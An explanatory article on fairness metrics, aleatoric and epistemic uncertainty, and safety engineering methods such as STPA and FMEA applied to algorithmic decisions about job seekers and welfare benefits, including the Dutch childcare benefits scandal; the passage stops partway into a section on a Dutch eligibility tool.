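# Safety and Fairness in Machine Learning Systems That Decide About People

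## Decision systems, fairness metrics and two kinds of uncertainty

Public agencies, lenders, hospitals and employers use predictions from data to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a treatment or an inspection. A statistical model fitted to records of past cases estimates an outcome for each person, and an official or a fixed rule acts on the estimate. The model and the people, procedures, organisations and rules through which it affects anyone form a socio-technical system. A decision system is a socio-technical system that uses predictions to make or support decisions about people.

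Researchers often check decision systems for fairness between groups, but much less often for safety, meaning the severe harm a system may cause and how much is unknown about it. Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer (2022) argued in *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* that models that estimate their own uncertainty can help with both, and tried the idea on German records of job seekers.

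An employment office might use a model to estimate the probability that a newly registered job seeker will still be unemployed after 12 months. The office then uses this probability, the score, to assign a limited number of places on support programmes. Australia has scored job seekers in a similar way since the 1990s, as Kern, Bach and colleagues report in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021). *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) describes how the Flemish employment service uses scores to help caseworkers choose whom to contact first. In Germany, caseworkers still made most such assessments themselves in 2021, so the German studies are simulations on administrative records, not audits of a working system.

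### Predicting and deciding

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) formally separates the office's two tasks, prediction and decision. In the prediction task, the office uses the features and known outcomes of past clients to find a function that gives a good estimate of a new client's outcome from that client's features. In the decision task, the office chooses what to do given that estimate. It needs a distribution rule, which states what attribute a client must have to receive a given amount of the resource. Often nobody can observe that attribute yet, so the office uses the prediction in its place.

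Kern and colleagues trained models on German records from 2010 to 2015 to predict which spells of unemployment would last longer than 12 months, and tested them on 89,710 spells that began in 2016. Over the whole period, about 15% of spells lasted that long. If the office had supported the 10% of cases that the best model scored highest, it would have reached 29% of the spells that lasted longer than 12 months. Supporting the top 25% would have reached 58% of them, but only about 30% of the selected spells lasted that long.

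Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used similar records in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, and their model explained 15% of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed. In these records, 15% of job seekers were unemployed for more than 12 months. To reach three quarters of them, an office using the model would have to support about 40% of all job seekers. At this level of accuracy, adding support places generally reached more of them than an equal-sized gain in explained variance. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) accordingly treats the number of job seekers who can get extra attention as a design choice, alongside the model.

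An employment office can use the same scores to allocate places in different ways. It might support the people with the highest scores, as many countries appear to do. It might instead support the middle band, as the Austrian employment service reportedly planned to do, on the assumption that people with good prospects would find work alone. The Austrian service mostly referred those with the poorest prospects to an outside institution. An office could also support the people who would gain most from a programme, but it would then need to predict the programme's effect on each person. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* objects that nobody has made a substantive case for treating predicted long-term unemployment as an estimate of whether a programme works. A man two years from retirement may have a very high score but gain nothing from a course in writing applications.

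### What surrounds the model

A caseworker who reads a score may decide not to follow it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in American courts, where judges receive scores for defendants but do not follow them consistently. A developer might promise that certain cutoffs keep the difference between racial groups below some percentage. Once judges override some of the recommendations, the cutoffs in force are no longer the ones the developer tested, and the promise may fail. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, because the developer has tested only one part of the system when fairness is a property of the whole system. Their evidence is about judges, but an office where caseworkers make the final decision has the same structure.

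Job seekers can also influence the outcome. In the example, anyone who does not get a place may appeal, and a successful appeal changes who receives support without changing any scores. The reasons for a decision can matter too. Selbst and colleagues point out that discrimination law is mostly procedural. An employer who dismisses a worker because of her race breaks the law, but dismissing her for another reason may be legal, even though she loses her job either way. Comparing rates between groups does not distinguish the two dismissals.

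The office trains its model on labels, which are outcomes recorded by past administration. Under German law, people are long-term unemployed after more than a year of continuous unemployment, and time on a training measure does not interrupt the count. Kern and colleagues note that a recorded spell can also end without a job, because some people stop contacting the office. Someone who gives up after five months therefore enters the data as a short spell, just like someone who found work.

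The records also date largely from years when caseworkers sorted job seekers into profiles and gave special support to those they expected to need more than 12 months to find work. Where that support worked, the label shows a short spell of unemployment. A model trained on such labels will tend to give low scores to people who did well because they had help, and an office that relies on the scores could then withdraw that help.

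### Four definitions of fairness

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. The common ones can be computed from an invented table of 200 job seekers in two groups. The model gives each person a score of 0.6 or 0.2, and the office gives support to everyone with 0.6. The outcomes are what would have happened without support.

| Group | Score | Job seekers | Still unemployed after 12 months | Support |
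|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | no |
| 2 | 0.6 | 25 | 15 | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 75 | 15 | no |

G is the group and S is the score. D = 1 means that the office offers support, and Y = 1 means that the person is still unemployed after 12 months.

**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires the same rate of support in both groups:

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = 2)

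In the table the rates are 50/100 = 50% and 25/100 = 25%, so parity fails by 25 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this definition. First, the office could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group 1 and at random in group 2, as long as it chose the same percentage of each. Second, a perfect forecast would violate it here, because 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 stay unemployed.

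Parity also depends as much on the rule for distributing support as on the model. In the German records, Kern and colleagues found that giving support to job seekers with the top 25% of scores meant selecting non-Germans 12 percentage points less often than Germans. With the same model, giving support to the middle half meant selecting non-Germans 23 points more often. The predictors did not include nationality or gender.

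**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only people with the same outcome:

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | G = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who stay unemployed, 30 of 40 in group 1 (75%) and 15 of 30 in group 2 (50%) receive support. Among people who do not, 20 of 60 in group 1 (33%) and 10 of 70 in group 2 (14%) receive it. The rates differ between groups for both outcomes, so equalized odds fails. The gap at y = 1 matters more here because it concerns people who need a place and don't get one, whereas giving someone an unnecessary place does them little harm. Hardt and colleagues use the term equal opportunity for the weaker condition that requires equal rates for just one outcome.

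Such comparisons are imprecise when groups are small. The 25-point gap at y = 1 is calculated from 70 people, and if they are a random sample from a larger population, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 47 points. For this reason, Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should run statistical tests instead of comparing one number with a fixed limit.

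**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration within groups requires that agreement in each group separately, for every score s and every group g:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

The table passes this test because people with the same score are equally likely to stay unemployed in both groups. With a score of 0.6, 30 of 50 people in one group and 15 of 25 in the other stay unemployed, which is 60% in each. With a score of 0.2, it is 10 of 50 and 15 of 75, or 20%. A caseworker can therefore read a score the same way for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that conditions of these two types conflict outside special cases, which is why the table passes this test but fails equalized odds.

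Calibration is also easier to achieve than it looks. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that it guarantees neither accurate scores nor equitable decisions. If everyone in group 1 of the table were given a score of 0.4 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.3, calibration within groups would still hold exactly. But the scores would no longer distinguish between members of the same group, and a cutoff at 0.35 would give support to all of group 1 and none of group 2.

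**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should receive similar treatment. Let d(x, x′) measure, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for that purpose, and let M(x) be the probabilities with which person x receives each possible decision. The requirement is, for every pair:

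TV(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between the two people's chances of support. Suppose d is the difference in their scores. A hard cutoff at 0.5 then breaks the condition, because two job seekers with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by only 0.02 in score but have chances of 0 and 1. A lottery in which each person's chance equals their score would satisfy the condition.

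The difference in scores may be the wrong choice for d, because a nurse with a foreign qualification and a nurse with a German one may have the same skills but different prospects. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would usually impose the measure or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They consider justifying the assumption that such a measure is available one of the hardest parts of their approach.

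### Two job seekers alike, and one like nobody else

A score of 0.5 can mean different things. Suppose two warehouse workers are both 45, with the same schooling, wages and employment history, and the records contain thousands of similar people. One worker finds a job after three months, and the other is still looking after fourteen. The model correctly gave both a score of 0.5, because about half of such people stay unemployed. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in outcomes that the available features cannot explain, however many cases the office collects.

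Now a 55-year-old woman registers for the first time, after running her own bakery for 25 years. The German administrative records leave out self-employed people, so her working life is missing from them, which is rare for someone her age. The model may give her 0.5 as well. The office's uncertainty about her is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that more or better data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point with coins. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias both give heads a probability of one half.

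A standard calculation separates the two kinds. Suppose two models fit the past records equally well. For the warehouse workers both give a probability of 0.5. For the baker one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, which again averages 0.5. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability p in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probability. That probability is 0.5 in all three cases, so the total is H(0.5) = 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies under each model, and the epistemic part is the remainder. For each warehouse worker, the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. For the baker, they are about 0.47 and 0.53 bits, so more than half of the uncertainty about her comes from not knowing which model is right.

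Epistemic uncertainty does not always disappear with more data, although textbooks often describe it that way. In the baker's case, another million records from the same source would add more warehouse workers and still leave out the bakery years. Young (2026) proved the point in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a minimal construction in which every training case is of one kind and the new case is of another, governed by a hidden fact that the training cases do not reflect. The epistemic uncertainty stays at one bit no matter how many such training cases are added, but a single observation of the other kind removes it. Real cases are noisier and would take more than one observation, but the office would still learn more about the baker by following up some former business owners than by enlarging its existing files.

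The boundary also depends on what the office measures. Suppose one warehouse worker has a driving licence and the other does not, but the records don't cover licences. Once the office asks about them, it can explain part of the variation that looked like chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra features can lower aleatoric uncertainty in practice, even though people often call it irreducible. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a model with more features needs more data to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty.

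Researchers disagree about how far the distinction holds up. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in it and offers a replacement, and *Position* (2026) reports that researchers mean widely different things by epistemic uncertainty. Even the rough distinction is useful to the office, because the warehouse workers and the baker call for different responses and the office cannot tell them apart by the score alone.

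Suppose the two groups in the table had identical counts, each with 50 people scored at 0.6, of whom 30 stay unemployed, and 50 scored at 0.2, of whom 10 do. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups would then all hold exactly, and a lottery weighted by score could add individual fairness. Something could still go badly wrong even if the office satisfied all four metrics.

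## When a wrong decision counts as a safety problem

Suppose a public agency uses a model to review a benefit paid to 10,000 households, in two groups of 5,000. The agency wrongly withdraws the benefit from 5% of each group. A fairness metric that compares these rates shows no difference. Yet 500 households have lost money they were entitled to, and some may be unable to pay the rent.

Suppose the benefit rules change, and nobody has checked how the model performs under the new ones. The agency knows only that the true rate is between 2% and 15%, so it may harm from 200 to 1,500 households. If the rate were the same in both groups, the metric would show no difference between them, whether the rate was 2% or 15%.

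### Risk and uncertainty about harm

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain them. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) and then *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applied this approach to machine learning, defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Under this definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity exceeds a threshold set by society, so a bad film recommendation does not count.

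Risk is the expected loss from outcomes when their probabilities are known. If the agency knew that the error rate was 5%, and errors were independent, about 457 to 543 households would wrongly lose the benefit in 95% of such reviews. The agency could plan its appeals staff around that range, but not around a number that might be 200 or 1,500.

Many engineers have treated safety as the opposite of risk. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, objects that this leaves out gaps in knowledge, because every evaluation of risk in a socio-technical system is an estimate. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a shipbuilder whose calculations show that a planned ship will almost certainly never sink. Lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, and the money would save more lives elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install them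 anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

An appeals process does a similar job for the benefits agency. It may look wasteful if tests have found few errors, but it protects households if the tests were wrong. However, this argument doesn't settle how much to spend on such protection. Any calculation may be wrong, so without some limit the same reasoning would justify every precaution.

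Some decision theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty and use probabilities for both. If the agency thought every rate from 2% to 15% equally likely, it would expect 850 wrongful withdrawals, the same number as if it knew the rate was 8.5%. But in the first case it could learn a lot by checking a sample before withdrawing anything, while in the second it would already know that the model needs improving. These theorists can account for that difference by calculating the value of the information from the sample. Whether or not the agency accepts the distinction, it needs to report the range as well as the expected total.

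Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal about knowledge and not a practical one. Suppose the agency checks 400 randomly chosen households and finds 20 wrongful withdrawals. The check narrows the plausible range to about 3% to 8%, or 300 to 800 households, but it helps only the 20 it found unless the agency acts on the result.

### Why a low average error is not enough

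Developers usually choose a model by minimising its average error on past cases. Let X be a person's features, Y the outcome and h(X) the model's prediction. A loss function L measures how far the prediction is from the outcome, for example (h(X) − Y)². In machine learning, the risk of a model is its expected loss:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here f is the probability density of features and outcomes. Nobody knows f, so developers take m past cases and minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss on those cases:

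R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1 to m

If the past cases are independent draws from f, and the developer limits the model's complexity, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as m grows. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several ways a model with low average error can still be unsafe.

The past cases may come from a different population. One of their examples is a model that predicts which IBM employees will resign within six months. Some features predicted well only because certain employees had joined through an acquisition and had contracts that required them to stay for a fixed time, so the pattern would not last. The training data also counted everyone still at the company as staying, including people who were about to resign. The benefits agency has a similar problem after its rule change, because its records describe decisions under the old rules.

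Even data from the right population may include almost nobody like a particular person, as with the baker at the employment office. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion. The prediction for that employee depends almost entirely on assumptions built into the model. Such cases barely affect the average error. If 10 of the 10,000 households are of a kind missing from the data, getting all 10 wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the model's error rate. The model may not flag them either. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether the training data cover a new case.

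An average also describes a long run of cases, but a real office handles a limited number. Suppose a small branch reviews 20 households with a model that is wrong 5% of the time. The branch should expect one error, but it has about a 1 in 13 chance of three or more. Its error rate could therefore be much higher than R(h), even with the best possible model.

The loss function is also a problem because it usually measures prediction error rather than the harm an error causes. Suppose one model wrongly withdraws 100 benefits and wrongly continues 400, while another wrongly withdraws 400 and wrongly continues 100. Both make 500 errors, but the second takes money from four times as many entitled households. A developer could give wrongful withdrawals more weight, but the weight would also have to depend on the household's features, since losing €300 a month may lead to eviction for one family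 and matter little to one with savings.

### Four engineering strategies

Möller and Hansson sorted their 24 principles into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh look for equivalents in machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen. For models, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend rules that people can read and features that cause the outcome. The IBM project wrote its decision trees out as rules, which is how the team discovered the effect of the acquisition contracts. An explanation added later to a complex model would not qualify, because the model does not use it to make predictions. Simpler models may be less accurate on data like the training data, and readable rules help only if a reader notices what is odd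 about them.

Safety reserves leave room for things to go worse than planned. An engineer might design a bridge to carry twice the maximum load it will meet in practice. For a model, let θ stand for something the developer does not know, such as which benefit rules will apply, and let R\*(θ) be the risk of the best model for that θ. The developer looks for the model h that minimises the worst ratio:

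max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

Suppose the best achievable error rates are 4% under the old rules and 6% under the new ones. Model A has error rates of 4% and 12%, and model B has 6% and 7%. Dividing each model's error rates by the best achievable rates gives A a worst ratio of 12/6 = 2 and B a worst ratio of 6/4 = 1.5, so the developer would choose B, although A does better under the old rules. This method protects households only against changes that the developer thought to include in θ.

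A system that fails safely does no harm when it stops working as intended. For example, a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. A model with a reject option can leave a case to a person instead of deciding it. In the IBM project, rare cases like the Australian employee's went to manual inspection, and Kaiser and colleagues propose sending job seekers with uncertain classifications to caseworkers. For the benefits agency, failing safely would also mean continuing to pay the household until an official has looked at the case.

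Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core system, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings. The people who run decision systems are often not specialists, so Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest software that warns them about mistakes in choosing training data or setting up tests. They also recommend open code and open data so that outsiders can look for hazards. A benefits agency could hardly publish household records, but it could let an independent auditor check a sample every month.

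### Fairness as a safety reserve

Varshney and Alemzadeh also treat fairness between groups as a kind of safety reserve. They propose that members of a protected group should face at most 5/4 of the risk of harm that others face:

E[L | protected group] / E[L | other group] ≤ 5/4

If 250 of the 5,000 households in one group wrongly lose the benefit, an equally large protected group could have at most 312 such cases.

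The formula above compares risk per person, as their text describes, but their printed version omits the division by group size. If the protected group made up 20% of all households, the printed version would allow its members up to five times the risk of everyone else. Varshney's earlier paper mistakenly gives the limit as a minimum of 4/5, which would require the protected group to face at least 80% of the other group's risk and would set no upper limit.

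Both numbers come from the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for turning this rule into a general metric. They point out that the ratio changes when it is calculated from unfavourable outcomes instead of favourable ones. Suppose the agency continues the benefit for 90% of the protected group and 95% of the other group. The ratio is 0.95, well above 4/5. But the agency withdraws the benefit from 10% and 5% respectively, a ratio of 2, far above 5/4. When the harmful outcome is rare, a limit of 5/4 on harm is much stricter than a limit of 4/5 on benefits.

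Unlike a bridge's safety factor, which allows for mistakes in the engineer's calculations, the 5/4 limit restricts the ratio between two groups' harm rates. Rates of 40% and 50% would satisfy it, and an agency could comply by harming more people in the group with the lower rate. The agency would therefore also need a cap on the total number harmed. If the cap were 500 households and the agency wanted a safety factor of 2, it would have to aim for no more than 250.

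### Who sets the threshold, and whose costs count

Varshney and Alemzadeh leave the harm threshold to society and the field of application, noting that people accept far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aviation. The National Academies similarly expect engineers, companies, regulators and the public to work out together how much risk is tolerable. Standards differ between fields. An error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, but safety engineers may require critical subsystems to fail less than once in a billion. Neither source covers how a benefits agency should choose its limit, or who should speak for the households.

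Losing a benefit may not count as a harm in the engineering sense. The National Academies' definition typically covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition uses cost instead, so it can include a lost benefit if the consequences are severe enough. That suits decision systems better, but any severity threshold can exclude small losses that affect many people. If an error cost each of the 10,000 households €20, the total would be €200,000, yet perhaps no household would have suffered a harm. An agency should therefore report such losses too, even if it doesn't call them a safety problem.

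How serious a wrong decision is also depends on whose point of view the developer adopts. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a system for approving solar panel loans to poor people in rural India. Applicants want approval whether or not their records suggest they can repay, while the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay. Society also wants the system to treat groups defined by gender or religion fairly. A standard loss function reflects the lender's view. Using applicants' surnames improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the system less fair, because surnames in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. Removing surnames might not make the system fair, since other features can carry the same information.

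In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney described the loss function as the place to encode society's values. But someone must first decide how to weigh a refused loan against an unpaid one, and the people affected may disagree. Applicants' wishes are also an imperfect guide to what harms them, because a loan they cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

### Delayed harms

A system might show someone an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one, which might eventually reduce that person's quality of life. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count this "delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue. They add that advertising systems learn from billions of data points and that companies can test them on millions of clicks, so there is little uncertainty left to reduce.

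This exclusion fits poorly with their own definition, in which severity determines whether an outcome is a harm. A lower salary for many years can cost more than a lost benefit. If nobody knows how likely that loss is, that is epistemic uncertainty, which they want safety work to reduce. Click data doesn't help much, because it shows which advertisements people open, not what those people earn five years later. Suppose a biased system hides advertisements for better-paid jobs from 100,000 women, and one in 1,000 would otherwise have got such a job and earned €5,000 more a year. Then 100 women lose €5,000 a year, and probably none of them knows it.

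Harms like this are also hard to discover through complaints, because a woman who never saw the advertisement would not know she had missed it. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that a system may pass as safe while causing invisible structural harm, and that developers may have to rely on users to point out that they have been disadvantaged.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a broader view in which AI safety covers all research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias and economic harm. They want people to judge such work on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm. They also object to treating AI safety as a branch of engineering, because that would leave out work on values and governance that does not use engineering methods. Deciding where to set the harm threshold is an example of such work.

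A safety assessment should include severe harm even when it is delayed. An agency would have no way to set priorities if every decision that might eventually make someone poorer were a safety issue, but the severity threshold already excludes most misplaced advertisements, which do little or no harm. Delayed harm is harder to measure, so the agency or company needs better data and may have to follow people for years to find out what happened to them.

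## Finding hazards in the whole decision process

An agency that has decided which harms to prevent still has to find out how its decision system could cause them. Testing the model is not enough, because severe harm can occur even when every part of the system works correctly. Suppose employers have three months to report wages to an income register. A father loses his job in March. In April, the benefits agency's software checks his family's claim against the register, which still shows his old salary, and recommends refusing the benefit. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, as instructed, and the family loses money it was entitled to.

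A system can also be safe when one of its parts is unreliable. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of households, but a flag only prompts an official to phone the household while the agency keeps paying. The calls waste staff time, but no household loses its rent money.

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, concluded that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this and six other lessons from her work to AI. Leveson also traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In the income register example, the flaw is the requirement to check claims against old data. Testing whether the software meets that requirement would not reveal the flaw.

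*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker claim that good results on accuracy and fairness tests are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. (AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not.) The two claims are compatible, because the model that wrongly flags 30% of households may harm nobody, but a responsible agency would still want a better one. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) likewise treats reliability as related to safety but different from it.

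A fairness metric gives evidence about only one component of the decision process. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a hospital model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the model's accuracy and fairness might find nothing wrong, yet a baby could die because a doctor misunderstood an alert or trusted it too much.

A component that works well in one system does not always work well in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing assured regulators about a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. A city relies on the same kind of evidence when it adopts a benefits model because the model passed a fairness audit elsewhere.

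### System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a benefit claim

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards by examining how each part of a system controls the others. Analysts repeat its four steps several times, adding detail each time. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps using a city's decisions about welfare benefits. Suppose a similar agency asks households to renew their housing benefit claims every year.

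The analysts start by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. For example, a household might not receive a benefit it is entitled to, or might be unable to get a wrong decision corrected. A loss does not have to pass a severity threshold, as a harm does in engineering safety, so the analysts can include the loss of anything that somebody values.

They then look for hazards that could lead to these losses. Stopping payments to an entitled household is a hazard, and it leads to severe harm if the household has no savings and the rent is due. The agency controls the payments, but not the household's savings or the landlord. Leveson's definition focuses on states like this one, which designers can prevent.

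In the second step, the analysts draw who controls whom, and what information comes back. For the housing benefit, the result might look like this:

| Controller | Controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | Agency managers | Sets rules and budget | Yearly report |
| Agency managers | Caseworkers | Set targets and instructions | Number of renewals decided |
| Supplier | Software | Updates it | Crash reports |
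| Software | Caseworkers | Recommends a decision | None |
| Caseworkers | Payment to the household | Continue, suspend or end it | Documents and complaints |

The software counts as a controller because caseworkers must justify in writing any decision that goes against its recommendation. If they could ignore it freely, the analysts might draw it as a source of information instead. The table already shows two gaps. Managers learn how many renewals their staff decide, but not how many of those decisions are wrong. The supplier hears about crashes, but not about justified complaints.

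Dobbe lists four conditions that a controller, such as a caseworker, must meet. The caseworker must know what to achieve and what to avoid, have the power to act, be able to see the state of the case, and understand how both the benefit process and the software work. A caseworker who cannot see the date of an income record does not meet the third condition, however careful he or she is.

Leveson treats operator error as a product of the operator's environment. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the test driver was looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency.

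The third step is to list unsafe control actions. The analysts take each action in the table and ask how it could lead to a hazard. For the caseworker there are four basic possibilities:

- The caseworker gives a harmful instruction, such as suspending the payment to an entitled household.
- The caseworker does not give a necessary one, such as overruling a wrong recommendation.
- The caseworker restores a wrongly suspended payment too late, after the rent is due.
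- The caseworker leaves a suspension in force too long, after the household has sent the missing payslip.

Each entry needs to state who acts, what that person does or fails to do, under what circumstances, and which hazard results. The circumstances matter because suspending a payment may be right when a household has moved abroad. De Troya and colleagues use a longer list of nine types, including actions taken with the wrong strength or in the wrong order.

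In the fourth step, the analysts write scenarios that explain why someone would take an unsafe action. The caseworker may suspend the family's payment because the register shows the father's old salary, the screen does not show the date of the record, and the caseworker believes that software that applies the law cannot be wrong. The caseworker can also accept a recommendation with one click, but must write an explanation for a supervisor to check in order to reject it. Leveson warns against reducing such a case to a chain of events with one root cause. Retraining the caseworker would not change the screen, the register or the paperwork.

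Finally, the analysts turn the scenarios into safety constraints and decide who must enforce each one. The agency might forbid caseworkers from suspending a payment based on an income record more than a month old unless the household has confirmed the record. The supplier might have to display the date of every record, and managers to send justified complaints to the supplier each week.

Leveson's design principles suggest further constraints. People should have more than one way to prevent a hazard, and they should be able to act in small steps and to notice and reverse mistakes before serious damage occurs. The agency could send a warning before it suspends a payment and let the household respond to someone other than the original caseworker.

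Such constraints can be expensive. Suppose the agency is about to withdraw a benefit of €300 a month from 1,200 households, 500 of which are entitled to it. Paying everyone for one more month while officials check the cases would cost €210,000 in payments to the 700 households that are not entitled, but it would protect the other 500 from losing a month's benefit. Analysts can use STPA to identify this choice, but not to determine whether the protection is worth the cost.

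Constraints also need maintenance because, according to Leveson, systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when organisations are under pressure to save money. An agency might introduce phone checks and then drop them two years later because they rarely find an error. Dobbe recommends audits, investigations and reporting systems to catch such changes, and a new analysis when the system changes.

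### Starting from component failures instead

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is an older method, which engineers have used since the 1940s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, compare it with STPA. A team lists what each component or step is supposed to do and how it could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores:

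Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A higher detection score has to mean the failure is harder to notice. Rismani and colleagues print this scale in reverse, which would give obvious failures priority over hidden ones.

Suppose the benefits software sometimes cannot read a scanned payslip. The team scores this failure 6 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which multiply to 90. The software might also apply last year's income limit, which the team scores 9, 2 and 4, giving 72. The team would deal with the payslips first, although the wrong income limit would do more damage each time. A team that cares about severe harm should therefore look at the severity scores separately.

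FMEA is good at finding parts that break. It could easily miss the case of the father with the old salary, since the register, the software and the caseworker all did what they were supposed to. A careful team could still catch it by analysing the steps of the decision instead of the software and listing "decides on outdated income" as a failure. STPA makes such cases harder to miss because analysts ask when a correctly executed action would be unsafe.

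### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and for years it wrongly accused many of them of fraud. Dobbe puts the number at more than 26,000 families. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and there were forced divorces and suicides. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the administration had used a risk classification system. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

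According to Dobbe, the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. A fairness audit might have found this. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the administration's main procedures and found three other problems, which could harm families in any group.

Several divisions of the tax administration could enter and change fraud signals in a central database, but they followed different standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had entered a signal, changed it or acted on it. The divisions' procedures then developed separately, and the quality of the data fell. Safety engineers call this a lack of control coordination, meaning that several controllers do the same job without a common procedure.

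The administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any new signal about a listed person and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test these models, creating a feedback loop in which suspicion led to more scrutiny. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. If the extra checks gave a listed person a 5% chance each year of a wrong finding of fraud, the chance of at least one over 4.8 years would be about 22%.

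The third problem was a checkbox labelled "1x1". The administration ticked it by default for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. The tick meant that the case still needed individual assessment, but caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and thought it marked proven fraud. They therefore denied these people a personal payment plan, which might have let some of them repay their debts gradually.

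None of these problems required the software to malfunction. Each suggests a fairly simple constraint. One division could have been responsible for each signal, people could have left the list automatically unless an official renewed the suspicion, and the checkbox could have read "not yet assessed". However, Enbergs and colleagues already knew the outcome. Their analysis explains part of the scandal well, but it does not show that analysts would have found the same problems beforehand.

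### An eligibility tool and a fraud model

De Troya and colleagues applied STPA to Avola, a tool that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city still use to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine, not a learned model. People translate the law into rules, and the software applies them. It has no training data that could be biased, but a caseworker can still accept a wrong recommendation.

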